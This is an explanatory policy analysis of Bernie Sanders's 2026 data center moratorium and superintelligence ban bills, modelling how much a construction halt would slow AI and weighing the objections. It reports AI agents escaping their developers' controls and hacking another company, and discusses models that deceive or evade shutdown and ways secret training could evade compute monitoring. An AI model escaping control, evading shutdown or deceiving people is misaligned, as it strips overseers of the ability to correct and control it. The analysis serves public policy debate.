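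The question was also about a more drastic step than his bill. Stopping all AI data centers would shut down services that businesses use every day, while the bill would leave existing sites running. Halting construction would still remove a large amount of investment at once, and it could frighten investors, because stock markets have become closely tied to AI. Tangermann points out that a recent plunge in the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, pulled down the whole US market.

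Sanders's answer is fair to the investors, who knew they were taking a risk, but much less fair to everyone else. An electrician on a data center site or a cook in a nearby diner did not decide to stake the economy on AI, and either could lose their job in a recession. Young people who are already having trouble getting hired could also be out of work, since employers usually cut hiring first when business is bad. Sanders's main argument is about protecting workers, so his failure to explain how he would support them during a halt is a serious gap.

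He could also have argued that a recession is coming anyway and will be worse if the building continues. Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN in November that heavy investment in a new technology eventually levels off and then shrinks. The only question for him was whether the result would be "a soft recession or something more dramatic". If Gensler is right, every data center that companies build now without enough paying customers adds to the eventual losses, and stopping earlier would limit them.

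This argument depends on knowing that the boom will end badly, and few people can tell a bubble from a sound investment in advance. AI companies' sales have grown very fast, so some of the new data centers will probably pay for themselves. A moratorium would stop those projects as well as the wasteful ones. It would also make data centers scarcer and existing ones more valuable, which would benefit some of the billionaires Sanders criticizes. Tighter limits on borrowing, or a slowdown announced a year ahead, would reduce the risk of a crash and be less likely to cause one than the immediate halt in Sanders's bill.

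## Would a halt to construction slow AI, or move it abroad?

A national halt to data center construction would probably slow AI development without coming close to stopping it. By a rough calculation, AI would still advance about as much in two years without new hardware as in 14 months at the old pace, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers. Companies would also try to build in other countries. The export ban in Sanders's bill would make that hard for the first few years, but it would apply to American allies as well as China.

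### How buildings limit AI

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the Moratorium Act as a pause in AI development, which assumes that AI can't advance as fast without new data centers. AI companies need computing power to train models, test new ideas and serve customers. More computing power requires more chips, which need buildings with enough electricity and cooling.

Some opponents reason the same way. Koopman and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI," and they object that a halt would ration progress through politics.

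The bill would limit total compute fairly tightly, because it bans upgrades as well as new buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. If the bill allowed upgrades, companies could get some of that gain by replacing old chips.

A halt would limit the companies that build the most advanced models less than it would limit AI compute as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In principle, they could get three to five times as much without new data centers by taking over everyone else's share. But they would have to outbid companies such as Google and Meta, so the real gain would be much smaller.

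A company could also move compute from its customers to its researchers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 66 percent of its compute on making AI more capable. Even if it dropped all its customers, it could increase that research by only half, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the work. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI services is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so a halt would make the choice between customers and research harder.

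Dean and Larsen want companies to do the opposite. In their example of a deliberate slowdown, capabilities research gets 20 percent of the compute and customers get 51 percent. That would immediately cut the company's research compute by 70 percent, while a halt to construction would not reduce the compute it already had. Outsiders may be able to see which choice a company makes, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute.

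### Training a model takes less compute than many people thought

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. A Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his view that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI's abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most advanced of their time, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations each to train.

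Existing data centers could do that many times over. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can do roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training. At that speed, about 32,000 H100s would finish 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in three months. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more than 20 times that much power. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in one training run.

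But he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for experiments, for generating artificial training data, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A halt would therefore do little to prevent the next training run, but it would limit the research that improves later models.

### A two-year halt, worked through

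To estimate the slowdown, we need to know how much of AI's progress comes from hardware and how much from software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and on the quality of its algorithms, *b*:

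*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

They estimated *k*, the benefit of extra compute, at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

The computing capacity of the largest AI data center is a reasonable guide to hardware growth. It doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. Multiplying that rate by the rate of software improvement gives the growth in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

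- In two ordinary years, effective compute grows by (6 × 3.3)², or about 390-fold.
- In two years with no new hardware, it grows by 6², or 36-fold.
- At the old pace of almost 20-fold a year, a 36-fold gain takes 1.2 years.

A two-year halt would thus delay AI by about ten months, and a one-year halt by about five.

The effect of a halt depends on how fast compute and efficiency grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year and growth in efficiency at two- to sixfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses threefold for efficiency. Ho and colleagues' estimates vary widely with the models they use to measure *k*, and one family gives 20-fold. The table shows how much progress a two-year halt would allow under each assumption.

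| Yearly gain in efficiency | If hardware normally grows 3.3-fold a year | If it normally grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.7 years' worth | 0.6 years' worth |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 20-fold | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Ho and colleagues' capability scale gives a similar result. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, and the researchers estimate that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. At that rate, a two-year halt would still allow a gain of 0.6 points, or about 1.1 years' worth of normal progress. This result comes from the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. With compute fixed, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so a two-year halt could allow between 0.4 and 1.8 years' worth of progress.

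### Why the delay could be longer

The example assumes that software would keep improving sixfold a year with no new hardware. It would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *R*<sup>0.45</sup>, where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *R* is research compute. If a halt kept research compute flat when it would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, then with the same amount of labor, software would be improving at 58 percent of its expected speed after one year and 34 percent after two. A two-year halt would then set progress back by considerably more than ten months.

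More research labor could make up for some of this. Under the same formula, ten times as much labor with no extra compute would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast. AI systems could supply much of that labor, but they also run on chips, so using them would leave less compute for experiments.

How much limits on compute would slow AI research is disputed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that research at the company had sped up over the past year. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow the company more than they would if AI accounted for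 80 percent. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Some algorithms also work better at larger scale, so past gains in efficiency may be partly due to growth in computing power. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research suggesting that past improvements would have looked much smaller if computing power had not grown.

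*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment consistent with this. Patel and Han trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and companies' private methods, so some of the gap between this figure and sixfold has other causes.

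Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with one released a few months or a year earlier, when training runs were not much smaller. In another of his invented examples, an apparent gain of about threefold shrinks to 2.5-fold after he adjusts for the growth in compute.

### Why the delay could be shorter

Software may now be improving faster than the sixfold estimate, which uses data only up to 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict unseen computer code. Since February 2026, the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. If better algorithms and data explain most of this, the bottom row of the table may be closer to the truth than the sixfold row. But the Chinese AI news outlet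 Jiqizhixin (机器之心) reports that a broader index of AI capability has not sped up as much.

The example also assumes that construction would otherwise continue at its recent pace, which investors have begun to doubt. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that through 2030 the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus expect construction to slow for that reason and think developers could use the time to work on useful applications. If hardware would only double each year without a halt, a two-year halt would delay AI by less than seven months.

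Companies might also make up some of the lost time. The bill would let them order chips during the halt, so they could install a large stock soon after Congress lifted it. At the recent rate, two years of missed growth is about elevenfold. Chipmakers would probably have cut production during the halt, but even a partial catch-up would bring a sudden jump in hardware on top of two years of better software.

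### Would companies build abroad instead?

Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 over their use of energy and land, but construction continued elsewhere in the region. Nat Purser notes in Asterisk that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She expects that an American moratorium would likewise move construction to places with weaker environmental rules, and that the United States would lose the influence that comes from hosting data centers. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026) predicts that Canada and Australia would gain the investment, and compares the shift to the loss of American manufacturing in the 1990s.

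Singapore is small enough that its neighbors could easily take its projects, but finding room elsewhere for the American buildout would be much harder. By Purser's figures, data center capacity in the Middle East, where the Gulf states are investing heavily, should grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. The United States expects 38 gigawatts in 2027 alone, according to Tom's Hardware. The Middle East's five-year increase is about 6 percent of that.

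The Gulf states could expand their plans if American projects had to move abroad. Saudi Arabia has earmarked $40 billion for AI, and companies have taken the largest American data centers from bare land to operation in under two years. But a host country would also need power plants, grid connections and skilled workers for many such projects at once. Relocation would therefore offset little of a halt's effect in the first year or two, but could offset much more later.

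A company that expected to resume construction in a year would probably wait, because a new site abroad would take longer than that to finish. The Moratorium Act has no end date, so it gives companies more reason to build abroad than a fixed-term halt would.

### The China objection

Interior Secretary Burgum, Trump's adviser David Sacks and Senator Fetterman objected that a moratorium would help China. Daly reported that Fetterman wrote, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China."

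The worry is that American companies would lose about ten months of progress over two years, by the estimate above, while Chinese companies could keep building. If China's best laboratories were less than ten months behind and matched the pace American companies had kept before the halt, they would take the lead. They could also use any methods that American researchers published. A country that leads in AI may also get to set the rules for it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that international safety standards "tend to follow power", and that a pause will no longer be possible once another country has won.

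This is a serious objection even for people who share Sanders's fear of losing control of AI, because a halt could increase the danger if it let a less cautious developer take the lead. In *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a writer who takes that fear seriously says that if someone is going to build powerful AI, they would rather it come from laboratories with safety researchers in a country with a free press.

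But the objection depends on how fast China can add hardware, which takes chips as well as buildings, and American export controls have limited its access to the best chips. Suppose, for illustration, that shortages hold China's hardware growth to 1.5-fold a year while its software improves sixfold. In two years, China would make about 1.5 years' worth of progress at the American pace before the halt, compared with 1.2 for the United States under a halt. China would therefore gain about three months on the United States, instead of the ten it would gain without the shortages. If there were no halt, the United States would gain about six months on China.

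### Would the export ban work?

The bill addresses both relocation and China mainly by banning exports of AI data center hardware to countries without comparable laws. Since no country appears to have such laws, a company could not simply ship its chips to Canada or the Gulf. TBPN Digest's prediction would come true only if the ban failed or those countries got chips elsewhere.

In the short run, the ban could be quite effective. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Purser agrees that the United States has significant leverage over their supply. Enforcement would be complicated because Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips that Nvidia designs, and many of them never pass through the United States. American rules already cover some foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, but the Commerce Department would need to apply similar rules to the whole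 world and catch smugglers.

The moratorium would not restrict chips already abroad. American and Chinese AI companies could still rent computers in Europe or Asia. Foreign data centers would become more valuable, as would existing American ones.

The effect on allies is the bigger problem. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan makes the chips. The United States relies on all three to help keep this technology from China. If it cut off chips to their data centers until they adopted American-style rules on union jobs and subsidies, they would have less reason to help and might start buying Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers now struggle to compete with Nvidia abroad, and the bill would remove Nvidia from almost every foreign market.

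Purser warns that long-lasting controls have already pushed China to use chips more efficiently and build its own supply chain. She would keep strong controls but separate them from the bill's domestic goals. In an exchange under her Asterisk article, a reader pointed out that the bill's conditions do include protecting humanity from AI's existential risks, but a country would have to meet all the others too. A ban that exempted countries with strong safety laws would do less to slow AI worldwide, but the United States could probably sustain it longer.

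### Could other countries agree to slow down too?

An international agreement would answer the China objection more directly, and Sanders has since proposed a treaty. Governments would want to check compliance, and large data centers are easier to find than software. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that inspectors would have to watch ever smaller amounts of compute as efficiency improved. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, training that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations now will take less than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Fewer than 1,000 H100 chips could do that in three months, and a ban on large data centers would not reveal a project of that size.

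Anthropic's disclosure has made some people more pessimistic about verification. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted anonymously on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because secret projects might already have enough chips to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, and that the strongest ones may have needed more compute. How long an agreement could delay the most dangerous abilities depends on how much compute they require.

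### What AI safety researchers and policy analysts think

People who want to slow AI disagree about whether a data center halt is a good way to do it. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* estimates that even a year-long freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months, which fits the five months calculated above. Companies would keep using their existing data centers, and investors would pay for better research or for power plants to use after the halt.

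The writer is more worried about politics. Many people oppose data centers because of the water and electricity they use, and the writer fears that a moratorium would make AI safety look like a left-wing environmental cause, and that Republicans might then reject later measures that would do more good. The writer also sees possible benefits. A halt of 6 to 12 months might push some important decisions to the next president, and a bill that failed could still make the idea of a pause more respectable. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called in November for a moratorium, which is some evidence against a purely partisan backlash, although he asked for guarantees on electricity rates, not AI safety.

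Purser calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute and limits compute to slow AI. She contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials that governments can control. Apart from advanced chips, a data center needs mostly land, electricity, cooling and fiber. She wants Congress to let a federal AI safety institute require tests of the most advanced models. That would address dangerous models directly, but it would not slow companies whose models passed.

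Supporters reasonably argue that even a delay of five or ten months could be valuable if dangerous AI is only a few years away, and that officials can enforce a construction ban with less technical expertise than they would need to enforce a limit on research. Some also like the proposal because it would do much more to end the AI race if every country adopted it. The AI Now Institute instead wants a time-limited halt so that states, local governments and utility regulators can write protections for residents, which could be worthwhile even if AI advanced at full speed.

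How people use the delay matters as much as how long it lasts. A reader who replied to the essay warned that a halt would let lagging competitors catch up, and that AI might advance suddenly once companies got more compute. The reader thought a pause would help only if people used it for safety work. The Moratorium Act would not require or fund that work. Companies short of compute might even cut their safety research to protect the work that makes money.

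Tadepalli's analysis and Dean and Larsen's proposal suggest limiting the compute that companies use for research. This would slow AI more directly than a construction ban and let companies keep serving customers, but it would depend on honest records of what each chip was doing. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat, though they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. A construction ban is much cruder but easier to verify, because an inspector can see whether a building is going up.

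In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international moratorium on AI development and thinks a halt to data centers "isn't enough". He and his coauthors propose that factories switch from chips that can train AI to "inference-only" chips, which could run approved models but not train new ones. They estimate that governments could find and control more than 99.9 percent of existing AI chips. If so, companies could keep building data centers for customers without speeding up development of more powerful AI. Sanders's bill, by contrast, would stop construction but leave companies free to train new models on the chips they already have.

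## Why did Sanders go on to demand a pause on AI itself?

Sanders asked three AI companies to pause development in August 2026, and on September 3 he announced a bill that would force them to. He had been worried about losing control of AI since at least December 2025, and over the summer he got stronger evidence when three companies reported that their models had escaped their control. A pause on development would also cover the training of new models on computers that companies already own, which his data center bill does not. He still wants to halt construction.

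### An old fear and a new remedy

Sanders told CNN in December that the fear of AI running the world was no longer outrageous. The idea of a ban was already in his data center bill, the Moratorium Act, in March. In its findings, he quoted Elon Musk's 2018 warning that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes". He also cited a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others, who wanted "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that the work was safe, and strong public support.

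By June, Sanders was hosting American and Chinese AI scientists at the Capitol and quoting Hinton and Bengio's warnings that AI could turn against humanity, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026). He was still promoting the data center bill as the remedy.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its controls and hacked into another company. Sanders has since cited the event as proof that the industry is losing control. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

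### The letter of August 10

Sanders wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on August 10, 2026, asking them to "Pause AI development." All three companies had reported models escaping their control. He added that researchers had just used AI to create new viruses, which he feared could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people.

Sanders based most of his argument on the companies' own promises to pause under certain conditions, and he wrote that "that moment is here." Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce, and OpenAI promised to halt at a "critical" threshold until it had strong safeguards.

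Sanders was right to hold the companies to their promises, but he didn't show that any model had met their own tests for stopping. He relied on the recent incidents and on a remark by the head of the CIA that AI models are "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The companies presumably decide for themselves when a model has reached a critical threshold, so they could answer that none had. The employees' statement didn't establish that a pause was due either, because they had asked for a way to pause if needed, while Sanders wanted the companies to stop at once.

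The letter doesn't mention data centers, electricity or jobs. It doesn't say how long the pause should last or which work should stop. Sanders warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did nothing. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* described an AI bill from a progressive like him as unlikely to become law in this Congress.

### What the Superintelligence Act would do

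Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. He was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. In their official summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as either of two things:

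- AI that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks.
- AI capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most advanced models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

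People who broke or tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence and could use export controls to prevent other countries from building it.

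### How the bill changed before the text came out

A September 3 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming", although some news reports, including MeriTalk's, said it was introduced that day. The sponsors released the full text on September 23. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill still had no number that afternoon, but other outlets reported that the sponsors had introduced it. If they did, it will lapse along with the Moratorium Act when this Congress ends in early January.

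The definition changed in those three weeks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the published text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, whereas matching it was enough before. The other half of the definition now covers the "destruction" of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

Dropping "match" matters a good deal because the September 3 wording could have let the government argue that a product already on sale was permanently illegal. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. The newer wording is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, but it still leaves room for dispute because a model could beat an average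 person at most tasks and lose to the best specialist in each of them.

The sponsors also limited the pause to systems that take 10<sup>25</sup> or more calculations to train. The agency became a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

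It is less clear whether the bill bans systems with dangerous abilities or only requires monitoring them. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. If Casar is right, the ban could cover models already in use. Hinton told CNN in December that AI had become better at deceiving people. Under a rule that only required monitoring, a company could try to train the ability out of its model and keep selling the model.

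### Stopping buildings and stopping models

| | Moratorium Act | Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Construction and upgrades of AI data centers | Superintelligence, and for a time the development of other advanced AI |
| What brings a project under the law | AI use "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling | A system's abilities, or 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training |
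| When it would end | When Congress has passed AI laws and ends the halt | The ban, never. The pause, when the new department has staff and rules |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to 20 years in prison, and dissolution for companies |
| What officials would check | Building sites | Training records and tests of models |

The Superintelligence Act addresses the fear of losing control of AI much better than the Moratorium Act does. It would stop a company from training a more powerful model in an existing data center, which the Moratorium Act would allow. It also leaves out the conditions about union jobs, subsidies and utility bills that Nat Purser called a "grab bag". But it would do nothing for a town worried about its water, and little for an accountant whose employer can automate the work with today's models.

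Enforcement would be harder. At the speeds used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chip, about 3,200 chips could do 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in three months, drawing around 4.5 megawatts. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has enough power for more than 200 training runs of that size at once. An inspector outside couldn't tell an illegal training run from ordinary work for customers, so the department would need access to company records or help from employees. Training a leading model takes many employees, and the threat of prison would make them less willing to take part in a secret project.

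The limit would also weaken with time. Ho and colleagues estimated that training became six times as efficient each year in the period up to 2025. If that continues, a model trained just under the limit about 15 months from now would be as capable as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that. Companies could therefore return to today's frontier without breaking the pause, unless they had reached superintelligence or Congress lowered the limit.

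Congress would not have to vote again to end the pause, an advantage over the Moratorium Act's open-ended halt, but the end would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked regulation could appoint people to write weak rules quickly, and one who neglected the department could prolong the pause by accident, because a department with vacancies is arguably not "fully staffed". A list of specific rules the department had to finish would have been a clearer test for ending the pause.

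### "Not enough"

On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were the July incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He wanted companies to have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to have time to confirm that they were. Altman and Musk said they agreed.

Sanders replied that this was "not enough", Common Dreams reported. He compared the industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who needs to brake hard, not just slow down. Companies could begin Amodei's plan without waiting for Congress. But they could also abandon it when a competitor pulled ahead, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Juliette Kayyem, a homeland security scholar at Harvard, told Amodei to cancel Anthropic's share sale if he wanted people to believe he was serious.

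In the same reply, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Xi was due in Washington later that month. Trump had already dismissed the industry's warnings, telling a reporter "It's going to be fine" and saying his main worry was falling behind China. At the United Nations on September 22, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate, and without inspections neither country could trust the other to keep to a ban.

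Sanders also tried to persuade other senators. His September 16 event was a private, bipartisan briefing, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), although Common Dreams called it a hearing. The majority party, then the Republicans, normally controls official hearings. The announced speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark, who had organized the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July incident.

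The day before, Sanders had spoken at a Washington conference hosted by Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute. Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) reported that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon spoke there too. Bannon also opposes data centers, so he is an ally on the right for both of Sanders's campaigns, though he has no vote in Congress.

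### What the polls measured

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Superintelligence Act soon after the announcement. Sixty-eight percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, according to results released on September 9. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 percent among Republicans.

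According to Common Dreams's paraphrase, the poll question was about a proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs. The article doesn't give the exact wording or name anyone who paid for the poll. A single question about both measures can't show how many people would support the pause but not the ban. The paraphrase also doesn't mention any downsides, such as slower medical research or China taking the lead in AI.

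An earlier survey suggests that voters' answers depend on the options they are given. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which studies public opinion on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to compare several approaches. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most preferred measures for using AI safely to either an outright ban or no regulation. Some people may have changed their minds after the July incident, but it is at least as likely that many voters will accept a ban when the alternative is to do nothing, and choose something milder when they can.

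### The case against the ban, and the replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposed the bill on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in a statement for ITIF (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. He said AI's benefits were already tangible while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative", and wanted safety work to proceed alongside development.

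On benefits, Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too was excited about "medical breakthroughs". That answer works for the temporary pause, since researchers could keep using smaller systems, but less well for the permanent ban. If only a superintelligence could find a certain cure, the ban would rule out that cure for good, even if scientists later learned to build a superintelligence safely. The statement by Hinton and Bengio that Sanders quoted in March allowed for that possibility, and he could have copied its condition into the bill.

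Castro is right that nobody has shown that AI will destroy humanity. The July incident showed only that a company could lose control of agents during a test. But some of the people closest to the technology take the larger danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill because he thought catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill and thought superintelligence might go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). These are personal judgments, but Congress would not let an airline fly if its own engineers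 gave such odds of a crash.

Castro's other objection was that China would not stop just because the United States did. This is a stronger argument against the Superintelligence Act than against a construction halt, because during a development pause American companies' best models would improve much more slowly, and China could use the time to catch up. The sponsors' answer is the treaty, but the pause would begin before anyone had signed one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, objected to pausing before there was a treaty. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address the concern about China.

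A better reply starts from Trump's claim to the United Nations that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, it could pause briefly during negotiations and still not fall behind, and it could end the pause if the talks failed. The bill doesn't provide for that, because the pause would end when the new department was ready, whatever China did.

Some AI safety advocates also had reservations about Sanders's proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a much milder measure on the same day Sanders announced his. Common Dreams reported that their Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, so it wouldn't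 stop a reckless company.

Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that likely Democratic presidential candidates had avoided backing Sanders's call for a pause even before he announced the bill. Midterm candidates were more willing to support a pause on data centers. That is understandable, because voters can see data centers near their homes, but few have had to form an opinion about how AI is trained.

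### Why he still wants both

Sanders still supports the data center halt. In late November, he defended it on *The Diary of a CEO* when the interviewer warned of a recession. Will Lawrence, the Michigan Democrat who won a House seat that month, had campaigned for a pause on both AI models and data center construction.

Neither bill would make the other unnecessary. A federal department that approved AI models before release would largely meet the first of the Moratorium Act's eight conditions, but not the others, such as those on jobs and utility bills. If Congress passed only the Superintelligence Act, companies could keep building data centers during the pause. At the recent rate of growth, the largest data center would have about 11 times as much computing power after two years. Once the pause ended, its owner could use all of that power to train the next model.
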